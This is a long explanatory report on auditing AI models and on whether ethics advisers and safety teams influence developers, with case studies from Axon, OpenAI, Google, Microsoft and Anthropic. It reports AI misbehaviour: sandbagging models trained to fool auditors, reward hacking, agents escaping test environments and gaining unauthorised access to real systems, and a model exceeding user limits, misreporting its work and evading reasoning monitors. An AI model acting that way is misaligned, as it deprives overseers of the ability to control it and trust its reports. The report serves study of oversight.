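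White-box access helped the auditors less than they had hoped. Their deception detectors identified one sandbagging model but also raised false alarms, and the auditors struggled to tell when to trust them. Further training was more useful. After training on a single correct answer to a question from the test, every sandbagging model showed its full ability. Some models that were not sandbagging also improved, so improvement did not prove that a model had been sandbagging. Evaluators who mainly want to know how dangerous a model could be may not need that proof, but they do need permission to train the model.

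Taylor and colleagues point out that their game may have been unusually hard because people had trained the models to fool auditors. A model that learned to sandbag on its own might reveal this in its written reasoning, though it might also adapt to the auditors' methods. The study had only one team of auditors, so its results cannot give a reliable error rate.

### When inside access helps

Sheshadri and colleagues replaced the human auditors with an AI agent, which can repeat an investigation many times. They planted 14 habits in separate copies of Llama, using four combinations of training methods for each habit, which made 56 models. They then trained all the models not to confess. The agent, which ran on Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5, investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools. It could make ten guesses at the end of each attempt, and the attempt counted as a success if one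 of them was right.

With an ordinary chat interface, the agent succeeded in 35.5 per cent of attempts. The best results came from black-box tools that used another AI model to write many varied prompts. The best of these had the model continue plain text instead of answering as an assistant, and raised the success rate to 58 per cent. White-box tools did less well. They raised average success from 40.2 to 46.9 per cent on the models that were easiest to audit, but made the agent slightly worse on models with stronger training against confession.

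One reason was that the agent could not always use what the tools revealed. In a model that cheated at programming problems, a white-box tool picked out activity related to the format of competitive programming questions, but the agent still asked general questions about puzzles and code and missed the cheating. Noisy tools also led it to follow false leads.

These results do not show that developers can safely restrict auditors to a chat window. Having a model continue plain text counts as black-box access because the auditor never looks inside the model, but a developer could easily disable this feature. The agent also had no access to the training data, unlike the successful team in Marks's game. The planted habits came from narrow additional training, which may leave clearer traces than a fault that develops over a model's whole training. Even so, the best tools improved on the chat interface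 by at most 2.1 percentage points for the hardest group of models.

Black-box audits work best when a model's written reasoning reveals its bias. *How to train your model organism* (2026) describes models with planted clinical biases and an agent that tried to identify those biases. The success of black-box audits correlated closely (0.79) with how often a model openly used its bias in its reasoning. Evaluators therefore have good reason to ask for a model's unedited reasoning, even if they cannot see its weights. The method would lose much of its value if developers trained models not to mention their biases in their reasoning.

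Goyal and colleagues trained small neural networks to audit models. To measure how much each factor helped, they varied the auditors' size, the number of queries they could make and how much of a model they could see. The benefit of greater access depended on the task.

For the first task, the auditor estimated how differently a model treated two groups:

gap = |average prediction for group A − average prediction for group B|

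In tests on 1,650 small models, seeing more of their internal workings reduced the error by only 0.01 to 0.03. For larger auditing networks, more queries reduced it by 0.04 to 0.10. This makes sense because the gap is a property of the model's outputs. In 2013 Yudkowsky recalled imagining a bank whose neural network rejected people with names common among black Americans, although the bank had prohibited the use of race, and he said something similar later happened. An outsider can detect such discrimination from enough decisions, without knowing how the network reached them.

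In the second task, a dishonest developer sometimes answered the auditor's query with the model's answer to a different one. Goyal and colleagues scored the auditor on how well it separated false responses from honest ones, where guessing scores 0.5 and perfect separation scores 1. An auditor who saw only the model's final answer scored about 0.5 however much data it had. On average, the score rose by 0.08 when the auditor could also see the number behind the answer, by a further 0.06 with the internal layer nearest the output, and by 0.05 with the layer nearest the input. If the developer might be cheating, an auditor therefore can't make up for limited access by sending more queries.

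The auditor's third task was to detect lies by four language models, including versions of Llama and Qwen. Access to the internal layer nearest the output raised the score by 0.13 on average, and each deeper layer added 0.01 or less. The auditor scored 0.90 with 3,000 examples and no internal access, 0.92 with one layer and only 100 examples, and 0.98 with one layer and all 3,000. A developer that refuses to hand over a whole model could give auditors most of the benefit of internal access by showing them a single layer.

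Auditors do much worse when they do not know what sort of lie to expect. With full access and the most data, they scored an average of 0.99 on the kind of lie they had trained on and only 0.67 on other kinds. Auditors of Llama and Mistral did no better than guessing when the lie consisted of a model changing its usual answer under pressure. More access sometimes made the results worse, perhaps because the auditors learned details peculiar to their training examples.

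None of these experiments compares outsiders with the developer's own staff. A developer that has accidentally given a model a fault does not know where to look either. Its employees have more data, more time and a better idea of how training went, but they could give outsiders all three. The failures in these games are therefore stronger evidence that anyone would struggle to judge a model with current methods than that outsiders in particular would.

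### Models that recognise a test

A test is also less informative if the model detects that it is being tested. This complicated a project in which an outside evaluator, Apollo Research, tested models that OpenAI had trained. The two organisations published the results in September 2025 as *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training*. OpenAI had trained the models to reason about written rules against deception before acting. Apollo tested them for covert actions, in which a model does something its user would not want and hides it. The trained models took fewer covert actions.

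But *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) notes that the rate changed when researchers added or removed thoughts about being in a test from a model's written reasoning. Part of the improvement may therefore have come from models behaving better because they suspected a test. The project still shows how outsiders can contribute to safety work on a model they did not design, although only OpenAI could apply the training to its models.

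Researchers disagree about how much it matters that models can recognise when they are being tested. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* cites work by Berglund and colleagues in which frontier models, when asked, distinguished tests from real use well above chance. It also cites a 2026 study by Knecht and colleagues, who edited thoughts about being tested in the written reasoning of openly available models and found small effects at most. This method would not reveal awareness that a model never puts into words. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026), which covers eight experiments on 37 open models, distinguishes detecting a test from behaving differently because of it. It warns that safety claims based on benchmarks can mislead unless researchers state which kind of awareness they measured.

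### What evaluators say about their own tests

In NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026), Alex Mallen of Redwood Research says it is very difficult to make sure that test results apply much beyond the test's particular settings. In the same article, Anka Reuel, who studies evaluation at Stanford, says researchers do not yet know how to evaluate even the simplest AI systems effectively. She expects results to become less accurate as researchers move from single models to systems of several agents, because many more things can affect the outcome.

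Dan Selsam, a researcher at OpenAI, shares some of these doubts. He wrote that models are becoming so aware of their situation that people are losing the ability to test how the models behave when they believe nobody is watching. This is close to Yudkowsky's worry about a change of context, except that the model only has to notice the change, not become superintelligent first.

The evaluators still see value in their work. Conrad Stosz of the research group Transluce told NPR that test results are among the best evidence the industry has about the safety of its models. Mallen thinks there is now fairly strong evidence that when current systems cheat at a task, they are not pursuing some very long-term goal beyond it. This finding is important, but he did not extend it to future systems.

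Evaluators also run out of time. Dave Kasten of Palisade Research, which studies what AI systems can do, says outsiders often get only 10 to 14 days' notice to test a model before its release. SecureBio, a non-profit that tests models' knowledge of biology, agreed with OpenAI to have five working days to test GPT-6 Astra, but it received four and reduced the scope of its assessment. According to a voluntary standard that several evaluators have adopted, an independent evaluation often needs at least 20 working days.

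## Whether developers act on advice from ethics boards and ethics teams

Technology companies have had ethics boards and teams long enough to leave a record of how they respond to advice that would cost them money or delay a product.

Advice can fail because the adviser has no power to insist on it, has not seen enough of the product to give good advice, or has no working alternative to offer when engineers ask what they should do instead. Only the lack of an alternative is a reason for advisers to start building. An adviser without power needs something like a veto or a law, and one without access needs the company to share more information.

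### What ethics workers told researchers

For *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* (2023), Ali, Christin and colleagues interviewed 25 people, most of whom worked or had worked on ethics at technology companies. Four interviewees worked in machine learning without a focus on ethics. The researchers contacted more than 150 people, but many declined, some because of non-disclosure agreements. They also spent about 40 hours at talks, conferences and webinars in 2022. One of the four researchers worked at Google.

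The ethics workers found most of their colleagues friendly, and one said everybody she approached wanted to help. But senior managers had not given them the authority to demand changes before a launch, or enough staff and money to make those changes. The ethics workers had to rely on persuasion, so the outcome often depended on which colleagues they dealt with.

The first barrier was that product launches came before everything else. Product managers control a team's time and budget, and an ethics worker who wants a fairness test or better training data needs some of both. Teams often asked for advice only after training a model, when a major change would mean missing the launch date. Ethics workers had better experiences when they joined a project while the team was still deciding what to build.

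The second was that ethics is hard to measure. Companies judge teams by numbers such as revenue or monthly users. One intern, whose company made its money by keeping people on its platform, had to look for proof that allowing a harmful activity would lose the company more money than restricting it. He saw none while he was there. Engineers also wanted numbers. When an ethics worker recommended software that compares how well a model works for different groups of people, the engineers asked whether the passing score was 80 or 85 per cent. Often there was no clear answer and no legal standard to supply one.

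Frequent reorganisations were the third barrier. The same intern had three bosses in three months. Ethics workers had little formal authority, so they depended on personal relationships, and a reorganisation could separate them from the colleagues they had won over.

These conditions put individuals at risk. One man who had started his company's ethics programme left because he expected to have to blow the whistle if a serious problem came up near a launch, with nothing to protect him.

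Ali and colleagues heard mostly from people on the ethics side, who may blame managers for not acting on advice that was impractical. The one director they interviewed at a large company said he had never needed to consult the fairness team, because each product team had its own standards and the company was well managed. Academics had repeatedly criticised that company for racial bias in its algorithms.

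The researchers also asked ten product managers they knew at large technology companies about their employers' ethics teams. Six replied, and only one had heard of such a team at their company. The sample is tiny, but it suggests that many products may go on sale without an ethics team having had a chance to advise on them.

### How ethics work reached products

*Minimum Viable Ethics* (Ahlawat, Winecoff and Mayer, 2024) looked more closely at what happened to the advice. It draws on interviews, conducted between February and July 2023, with 26 people who worked or had recently worked on AI ethics at eight companies in the United States. Half came from social media companies and half from companies that sell technology to businesses. They included engineers, product managers and researchers, so many of them could build things themselves.

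The researchers asked first whether ethics staff could get a company to adopt a new practice, and then whether the practice changed any products. The staff did get some practices adopted. At several companies, a product had to pass an ethics review before release, alongside the usual privacy and security reviews. Reviewers demanded essential changes immediately and left others for a later version. Elsewhere, ethics staff added fairness measurements to the software that engineers use to compare two versions of a product, so that engineers could see how a change affected fairness alongside how it affected business.

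Changing the products was harder than adding measurements, because acting on a measurement may mean removing a feature or postponing a launch. An interviewee whose team had added one of these fairness measurements said that getting people to act on it was a separate challenge. Another, at a company with well-defined ethics guidelines and release procedures, joined a major project three months before launch and was told, "It doesn't matter what you find or what you think. Do your best."

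In one dispute, an ethics team wanted a generative AI product to restrict certain sensitive requests and its answers to them, because people might misuse it. The product team considered the ability to answer these requests an important selling point. After some negotiation, the product team kept this ability and accepted stricter limits on other parts of the system.

Ahlawat and colleagues found three arguments that did persuade product teams:

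- The law required the change, or soon would. One interviewee said that a single lawyer who called something a legal requirement could override any amount of opposition from executives.
- The change would make the product better. Customers are less likely to buy a language model that produces insults or invents facts, for instance.
- The company was in a crisis. During elections, public unrest or a scandal, ethics staff briefly had more say over products, and some of their emergency measures led to longer projects.

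Their title plays on the term "minimum viable product", the simplest version of a product that a company can release. Ethics staff could get work done if it reduced a legal risk or improved the product, but had great difficulty with anything else. A manager who worked on fairness said there was virtually no way to start a project that clearly harmed the product's results and addressed no near-term legal risk. Legal work could also displace other work. One interviewee's team had moved from explaining to users how a system worked to making sure the company complied with the law.

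Some interviewees thought product managers should have the final say. They saw their job as giving accurate information to managers who also had to consider costs and the benefits to users. If they were right, a company that rejects some of its ethics team's advice may be weighing it sensibly.

Neither study shows how often companies follow advice. Ethics staff at the eight companies often did not know how product teams had reached their decisions. Ali and colleagues mention a survey in which 80 per cent of people who audit algorithms said they had made recommendations that nobody carried out. That group would include an auditor with 50 successful recommendations and one rejected one, so the figure does not measure the share of recommendations that companies carry out.

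### Axon and the Taser drone

Axon, an American company that makes Taser stun guns and body cameras for the police, appointed an AI ethics board of outside experts in 2018. It showed the board products it was still considering, but the board could only advise.

For some years Axon often followed its ethics board's advice. In its first report, in 2019, the board concluded that face recognition was not reliable enough for body cameras, and Axon agreed not to use it on them. In the Policing Project's *Statement of Resigning Axon AI Ethics Board Members* (2022), nine members recalled other successes. Axon had withdrawn a tool for collecting data from social media, supported laws to control the use of licence plate readers, and set up a panel of community leaders because the board insisted that Axon's ultimate customer should be the community, not the police.

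Rick Smith, Axon's chief executive, also wanted to put Tasers on drones. According to Fortune (2022), he had been promoting such drones for schools since at least 2019, when he described the idea in a book. In spring 2022 Axon asked the board about a small trial in which police would use the drone only where it might let them avoid firing a gun. The board voted 8–4 against the trial. Its members knew that Axon might go ahead anyway, so they also proposed controls for the trial and began writing a public report.

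After a gunman killed 21 people at a school in Uvalde, Texas, Axon announced a much larger plan on 2 June, to station armed drones in schools and other public places and link them to surveillance cameras. The board had warned Axon for years against constant live surveillance, and its members had begged the company to hold back. Nine of them resigned four days after the announcement. They wrote that the drone had no realistic chance of solving the mass shooting problem, and that Axon had broken its commitment to consult them.

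Smith answered that it was unfortunate they had left before the company could hear and address their technical questions. Fronteras Desk's *Axon halts plans for Taser drone as 9 on ethics board resign* also quotes Barry Friedman, a law professor who had chaired the board. Friedman said that Axon could not have had anything ready for a couple of years, so he saw no reason to rush ahead without the board.

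Axon paused the project within days. According to Government Fleet's *Axon Pauses Development of Active Shooter Response Drone* (2022), the company said it had made the announcement to start a conversation. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF, 2022), a digital rights group with an employee among the nine, thanked both the board members who had resigned and the members of the public who had protested on social media. It is impossible to tell how much the resignations and the protests each contributed. But the board's vote had not stopped Axon, which paused the project only after the dispute became public.

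### Why Axon gave up face recognition, and why it came back

The advice on face recognition was easier for Axon to accept because the technology did not yet work well on body cameras. In 2019 Smith gave both ethical concerns and technical limits as reasons for his decision, according to Malwarebytes' *Canadian police trialing facial recognition bodycams* (2025). Axon gave up selling a feature that police departments wanted, but the feature would have been unreliable, and Axon could reconsider once the technology improved.

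In December 2025, police in Edmonton, Canada, began a limited trial of Axon cameras with face recognition. The Edmonton Police Service's *Police begin Proof of Concept testing of Facial Recognition* (2025) described the trial as a test of whether the technology was feasible. The system compares the faces of people near an officer with those of 6,341 people already flagged by the police. It does not report matches to the officer during the trial.

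Smith (2025), in *Exploring the future of responsible facial recognition on body-worn cameras*, wrote that Axon had stopped in 2019 because the technology was not ready for responsible use, and that it would still put ethics before deployment. He called the trial early-stage field research rather than a product launch. In an Associated Press report published in the Daily Herald, Friedman said he was concerned that Axon was going ahead without enough public debate, testing and expert scrutiny. He thought nobody should use technology with such serious drawbacks and risks without a clear indication of its benefits.

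The board therefore delayed face recognition on Axon's cameras by about six years. That is an achievement for a group without formal power, but Axon also had technical reasons to wait during that time. Smith was much more attached to the drone, and the advice against it did not depend on a fault that engineers could fix.

### OpenAI's council and erotic chats

In October 2025, OpenAI introduced an Expert Council on Well-Being and AI, whose members it had chosen. Most specialise in mental health, child development or how people use technology. OpenAI promised them regular meetings with its staff but stated that it remained responsible for its own decisions (*Expert Council on Well-Being and AI*, 2025).

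OpenAI had already consulted some of the members about parental controls for ChatGPT. They helped it decide which controls to build first and how to tell parents that a teenager might be in distress. The company said their comments had affected the tone of these messages. By its account, the advice changed a product, although OpenAI had already decided to introduce the controls.

Hours after OpenAI introduced the council, its chief executive, Sam Altman, announced that ChatGPT would allow erotic conversations for adults. The company told council members it was going ahead despite their strong reservations. When they met its representatives in January 2026, they unanimously opposed the plan. They warned that users could become emotionally dependent on ChatGPT and that children would find ways to access the erotic conversations. One member, referring to users who had killed themselves after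 forming intense bonds with the chatbot, said OpenAI risked creating a "sexy suicide coach". This account comes from unnamed sources in a Wall Street Journal report, which Hindustan Times republished as *OpenAI’s Bid to Allow X-rated Talk Is Freaking Out Its Own Advisers*.

OpenAI also had technical problems. At one point its system for estimating users' ages mistook about 12 per cent of minors for adults. ChatGPT had about 100 million users under 18 each week, so the error could have let millions of them into the erotic chats. A spokeswoman replied that the system performed about as well as others in the industry and no such system would ever be perfect. She said OpenAI trained its models not to encourage exclusive relationships. The company also planned to watch for long-term effects.

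OpenAI postponed ChatGPT's erotic chat feature in early March and shelved it indefinitely later that month. The Next Web's *OpenAI shelves erotic ChatGPT after staff, investors, & advisors revolt* (2026) attributes the decision to objections from staff, investors and advisors. According to Android Authority, OpenAI said it wanted to study the effects of sexually explicit chats and emotional attachment before deciding what to do. Crítica's *ChatGPT avalia liberar opção de conteúdo para adultos* (2026) reported that the feature still had no launch date in September.

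The council got the result it wanted, at least for now, but probably not by itself. The company heard the council's objections and decided to continue. It stopped after investors and employees had also complained and its age checks had proved unreliable. The council's warnings may have strengthened the employees' case, but no public evidence shows by how much.

OpenAI also employed an ethicist, Chloé Bakalar, from August 2025 to July 2026. She joined to work on, among other things, ethical approaches to developing models and how people interact with them. Free Press Journal's *Who Is Chloe Bakalar?* (2026) describes her as OpenAI's only dedicated ethicist and says the company had no replacement. OpenAI says that several of the teams developing its models do ethics work. Bakalar has given no public reason for leaving, so her departure is not evidence that the company ignored her.

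### Google and Microsoft

Google's Advanced Technology External Advisory Council did not last long enough to give any advice. Google appointed its eight members in March 2019 and planned four meetings for that year. More than 2,000 employees then signed a petition to remove one member, Kay Coles James, president of the conservative Heritage Foundation, because of her views on transgender people and immigration. Google dissolved the council on 4 April, about a week after announcing it, saying that it could not work as intended in the current environment. The episode shows that it matters a great deal who chooses the advisers, but it does not show whether Google would have acted on their advice.

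Google also had an Ethical AI team, led by the computer scientists Timnit Gebru and Margaret Mitchell, whose members could study the company's technology from inside. In 2020 Gebru, Mitchell and several colleagues wrote a paper warning about the energy needed to train large language models, the prejudices in text from the internet, and the risk that readers might mistake fluent sentences for understanding. A manager asked Gebru to withdraw the paper or remove Google employees' names from it. She said she would leave at a later date unless Google met certain conditions. Google told her it accepted her resignation immediately, but she maintains that it fired her.

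Jeff Dean, then head of Google's AI division, said the paper had reached reviewers only a day before its deadline and had ignored recent research on making models more efficient and less biased. Gebru's supporters believed the company was suppressing criticism of a technology it depended on. In February 2021 Google dismissed Mitchell too, saying she had moved confidential files out of the company. Many of the ethics workers in Ali and colleagues' study mentioned Gebru as an example of the risks that people from marginalised groups take in such jobs.

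Microsoft's Ethics and Society team worked more directly on products. It had about 30 members in 2020, but a reorganisation in October 2022 reduced it to seven, and Microsoft laid off the remaining members in March 2023. Former employees told the technology newsletter Platformer that the team had warned Microsoft that Bing Image Creator, which makes pictures from written descriptions, could imitate living artists so well that it might harm their business. The team suggested preventing users from entering living artists' names, but the former employees said Microsoft had not done so before it began releasing the program.

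Microsoft said it had modified the program before launch in response to the team's concerns. After closing the ethics team, it still had an Office of Responsible AI, which sets rules for the whole company, and it said it had hired more people to do ethics work in its product teams. But the closure removed people whose job was to turn the rules into product designs.

### How far the cases can be trusted

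The public hears about advice mainly when advisers resign, lose their jobs or talk to reporters. If a product manager accepts a suggestion in the first week of a project, there is nothing to report, and a confidentiality agreement may stop the adviser from mentioning it. Axon's withdrawal of its social media tool might never have become widely known if members of its ethics board had not listed it in their resignation letter.

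Companies also have reasons to publicise advice they accepted and keep quiet about advice they rejected. OpenAI described the help it had received with parental controls, but the council's objections to erotic chats came out through unnamed sources. Nobody can therefore work out from these cases how often companies follow advice. The cases are more useful for showing what happens when advice conflicts with something a chief executive or product team badly wants.

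### Would advisers have done better by building?

Advisers' lack of power explains most of the known failures. Axon's board understood the drone well enough to object to it, and OpenAI's council objected clearly before the company went ahead. Both groups wanted the company to hold back a release, which required no new technology. The interviews also support this explanation, since product teams often gave way when a lawyer said the law required a change, and the lawyer did not need to know how to build the product.

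Some ethics teams also had poor access. One team could not test a product through the connection real users would have, so its staff wrote programs to collect the product's answers. Other product teams kept their release dates secret. Better access would have improved the ethics teams' advice in those cases. It would have helped less at Axon, because its ethics board had already seen and rejected a milder version of the plan.

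Some evidence suggests that ethics teams need to offer an alternative. Ahlawat and colleagues found that conflicts over deadlines became worse when ethics teams had no engineers to lend. Much academic research on fairness was useless to the companies because it required them to know users' race or sex. One ethics team devised a simpler measure that reduced differences between individual users without that information. Other teams built filters for harmful content that any product in the company could use. Adopting a ready-made filter takes a product manager much less work than following a recommendation to develop one.

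Steinhardt predicted roughly this when he argued that more technical research would reduce the need for persuasion. But technical skill did not give advisers authority. Gebru was a computer scientist, and Microsoft's team had proposed a specific change to a product. The Next Web reports that OpenAI has also dissolved technical safety teams. Several people told Ali and colleagues about products that should not have used AI at all, and an adviser cannot make that recommendation more attractive by building a better model.

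Ethics advisers would therefore benefit from working with engineers when a company is willing to fix a fault but does not know how, or thinks the fix would take too long. AI alignment may be such a problem, because nobody yet has a reliable method to recommend. The companies in these disputes could have followed most of the advice without answering any of the hardest technical questions, so the disputes do not show whether Yudkowsky is right that ethicists overlook those questions.

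## Whether safety work survives inside a competing developer

Unlike most ethics advisers, technical safety researchers at frontier developers work on the models and can propose methods to engineers as well as raise objections. But they still depend on managers for computing power and time, and those managers are trying to release products before their rivals do. Since 2023 OpenAI has closed several safety teams and Anthropic has withdrawn a promise to pause. In 2026 both companies also delayed training or releases, sometimes because of what their own staff had found.

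### OpenAI's Superalignment team

In July 2023 OpenAI formed a team to find out, within four years, how people could control AI systems far more intelligent than themselves. It called the project Superalignment and promised it 20 per cent of the computing power the company had secured by then. The team's leaders were Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist and one of its founders, and Jan Leike, who had helped develop RLHF.

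The promise was less generous than it sounded because it did not cover computing power that OpenAI bought later. If the company's supply grew tenfold, the same amount would be only 2 per cent of the total. The team still produced some research, including an experiment published in December 2023 in which a weak model supervised a much stronger one, as a stand-in for people supervising a superhuman system. Supervised by a model at about the level of GPT-2, GPT-4 performed language tasks almost as well as GPT-3.5 and far better than its supervisor.

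Sutskever and Leike resigned in May 2024, and OpenAI dissolved the team less than a year after announcing it. Leike said he had disagreed with the company's leaders about its core priorities for some time. He wrote that his team had sometimes struggled to get computing power and that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". Unnamed sources told Fortune that month that OpenAI had never supplied the promised 20 per cent and had repeatedly turned down the team's requests for processors. Sutskever made no such complaint in public. He said he was confident that OpenAI would build safe AGI, and a month later announced a new company, Safe Superintelligence.

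OpenAI replied that it was moving the researchers into its other research groups, so that safety would be part of all its work. Altman accepted that the company had a lot more to do. He and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, said in a joint statement that it would be acceptable for safety standards to delay releases.

Spreading safety researchers around a company has some merit, since ethics workers had more success when they joined a project early. But a separate team has its own budget and a leader who can complain when the company cuts that budget. After OpenAI dispersed one such team, outsiders had no simple way to tell how much computing power went to the team's research.

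OpenAI later closed two smaller groups. In October 2024 it broke up its AGI Readiness team, which had advised the company on whether it and the world were prepared for very capable AI. The team's head, Miles Brundage, left because he wanted to publish more freely, and wrote that no frontier developer was ready for such AI. In February 2026 OpenAI disbanded its Mission Alignment team, which had about half a dozen members and explained the company's mission to employees and the public. The company described this as a routine reorganisation.

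OpenAI still had a safety systems group in 2026, after these closures, and Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that the company was increasing the computing power for research into how its models reason and act. Leike had meanwhile moved to Anthropic to do similar research. Safety researchers have some influence because they can threaten to join a competitor, but this did not get Leike the resources he wanted at OpenAI.

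### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, linking its models' capabilities to the safeguards it would need. According to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026), Anthropic had promised to pause training if its models' capabilities outgrew its ability to control them. Version 3.0 of the policy dropped this promise in February 2026. Anthropic would now consider holding back only if it had a significant lead over its competitors.

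Anthropic argued that if one developer paused while others continued without strong safeguards, the world could become less safe. The least careful companies would set the pace, and the developer that paused would lose its ability to do useful safety research. Its other reasons were that tests could not show clearly whether a model had crossed a dangerous threshold, that governments had done less than it had hoped, and that no company could achieve some of the strongest protections alone.

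Anthropic may be right that pausing alone would let less careful companies take the lead. But its promise to pause no longer applies when rivals are close, which is when it would be most useful, since a developer that is far ahead can wait without losing its lead. Critics had predicted that competition would have this effect. Neither outside advisers nor Anthropic's own safety researchers had the power to make the company keep its promise.

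The new policy relies more on public disclosure. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap* sets public goals for security, safeguards, alignment and government policy, and the company also publishes risk reports on its models. In one of these reports, in August 2026, it raised its estimate of the risk that misalignment will cause catastrophic harm from "very low" to "low".

The same report disclosed a lapse in Anthropic's use of classifiers meant to stop its models from helping anyone make a biological weapon. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* says the company left them off in chats with contractors from May 2025 to April 2026. Anthropic deserves credit for publishing this, but the lapse lasted eleven months at a company that considers such safeguards essential.

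### What Anthropic stopped in the spring

Anthropic also gave up some training progress in the month it dropped its promise. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes how staff noticed a model called Mythos Preview writing notes to "the reviewer" in its code, even on tasks where nobody had mentioned a reviewer. The model was also adding excessive disclaimers, which earned it a reward meant for honesty. Anthropic discarded three days of reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and receives a score, and resumed from a copy saved before the habits appeared.

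Anthropic was by then creating these practice tasks, known as environments, faster than it could check them. It also found that it had accidentally trained some models on their written reasoning, which might teach a model to hide what it is really thinking. In April the company stopped all changes to its environments for about a month while staff rebuilt the system. They flagged more than 10 per cent of the environments for faults such as impossible tasks or ways to cheat, and reinstated them only after repairing them.

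That same month, Anthropic's security staff judged that the company's exposure to attack was growing faster than they could strengthen its defences. Mythos was valuable enough to attract well-resourced thieves, and employees were using large numbers of AI agents. Anthropic moved about 150 product engineers to work on security, reliability and privacy. It also took some researchers off training and stopped developing most new product features. Teams could return to their usual work only after meeting strict conditions, which most had done by early summer.

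In both months the push came from inside the company, before the summer's publicised incidents. An adviser without authority could have recommended any of these measures, but only if Anthropic had shown them what was happening during training. Getting 150 engineers reassigned would have been harder for an adviser. Unlike Leike's team at OpenAI, Anthropic's security team could override other work, including research. Anthropic also had a commercial reason to act, because a thief who copied its model would have its main product.

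### The incidents of July

In July 2026 OpenAI's agents broke out of a test environment and attacked Hugging Face. OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to examine its own records, where it found three incidents in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems. A contractor's test environment had been connected to the internet by mistake. Anthropic paused external cyber tests of its unreleased models and briefly paused internal ones too. It also paused its riskier training environments for several weeks. Most reinforcement learning had resumed by the end of August, but some environments were still waiting for a manual review or better monitoring.

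Rep. Casar's office published a letter to Anthropic criticising its response. The letter pointed out that the earliest incident happened in April and went unnoticed for about three months. Anthropic began its search two days after OpenAI's announcement, and the letter said that nothing in Anthropic's account suggested its own systems would ever have found the incidents. Anthropic acknowledged that it had generally reviewed only a sample of test records after the fact. In a later assessment, it said its pre-release audits had not warned it of misalignment this severe.

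OpenAI had two reasons to slow down in August. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) mentions the attack and early evidence that an unreleased model, Astra, might reach the company's "Critical" level for cyber capabilities. A model at that level can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help. According to Axios, OpenAI told reporters that its new measures were not simply a reaction to the attack. However, the company stopped some work immediately after it.

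OpenAI paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release, and kept its largest planned run on hold for longer. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that smaller training runs and tests continued. The large run restarted on 28 August, once the company had put new security requirements in place, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026).

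The company wrote of "great cost and delays to frontier research" but gave no total. It did estimate that monitoring its models' reasoning and actions takes about 20 per cent as much computing power as running them. Developers rarely give figures for the resources that safety work uses, and monitoring continues to need computing power after a pause ends.

Outside advisers had a strong case for a pause after the July incidents, but they could not have imposed one. They also could not have identified the most dangerous training runs without detailed knowledge of OpenAI's systems.

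### OpenAI's second pause and a shelved model

On 20 September an OpenAI research model that was supposed to be offline exploited a gap in the network controls and reached a public chatbot. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* reports that the monitoring system raised an alert after 15 minutes, but OpenAI didn't stop the run for about two and a half hours. The company then halted training, tests and other uses of tools by its most capable models. It resumed training on 1 October, 11 days after the pause began, according to ANI's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*.

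While its frontier training was paused, OpenAI had teams of AI agents attack its defences. The agents found previously unknown software flaws that let them escape their restricted environments and reach the internet, and OpenAI repaired these before it resumed training. But a pause can end before outsiders know whether the repairs work. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that METR and Redwood Research had found several other weaknesses in a pilot review earlier in the year. OpenAI told them it had fixed those affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes.

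OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October, without an accident directly prompting the decision. Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* reports that internal tests found the model better than the previous version at complex tasks but worse at staying within the limits users had set. It sometimes continued without asking permission or used outside tools when this could be unsafe, and it gave less reliable accounts of what it had done. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns* adds that it did worse than its predecessor on two safety evaluations.

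Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said that GPT-6.1 Astra was less likely to give up before finishing a job, but that an agent that keeps going may also ignore a restriction. Jain said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" on scope and on reporting its work (Rai, 2026, *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*).

This is good evidence that safety staff can affect a release at a competing developer. OpenAI had a release date in mind and a more capable product, and its own tests counted against releasing it. But businesses do not want to buy an agent that exceeds its instructions and misreports the result, so OpenAI's commercial interests and safety standards overlapped. It had also just reported an embarrassing escape. Nobody outside OpenAI can tell how much each consideration influenced its leaders.

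An evaluator with early access could have found the same faults and advised OpenAI to wait. But the company would have been free to reject that advice, as it initially did when its well-being council opposed erotic chats.

OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, on 17 November, roughly two to seven weeks after GPT-6.1 might have appeared. The delay was therefore short, and OpenAI could keep selling GPT-6 Astra in the meantime. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) notes that the release came just days before Anthropic's shares began trading.

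It is not clear how much safer GPT-6.2 Astra is than earlier models. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reviews the safety document OpenAI published with it. The model performed about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests, but was more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting its work. Poor reporting was one of the reasons OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1. The new model also showed more signs of recognising tests and, in some tests, was better at evading the monitoring of its reasoning. Mowshowitz thought that equal scores meant OpenAI was losing ground, because he expected the tests to become more misleading as models improved. These comparisons are with GPT-6, however, so the new model may still be an improvement on GPT-6.1.

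### Anthropic's delay in November

On 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic would delay training its next model by at least six weeks. He said that no particular incident or security concern had prompted the decision, and that he wanted to hold the company to a higher standard (Ortutay, 2026, *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*). Anthropic had gone public 11 days earlier.

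Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* reports that the company planned to use the pause to move technical employees to safety, security and alignment projects, and to set up computers that protected its models better against theft. Anthropic also said it would wait 14 days before using a newly trained model to help develop later ones. Amodei wrote of "costly delays" in launching models internally and commercially.

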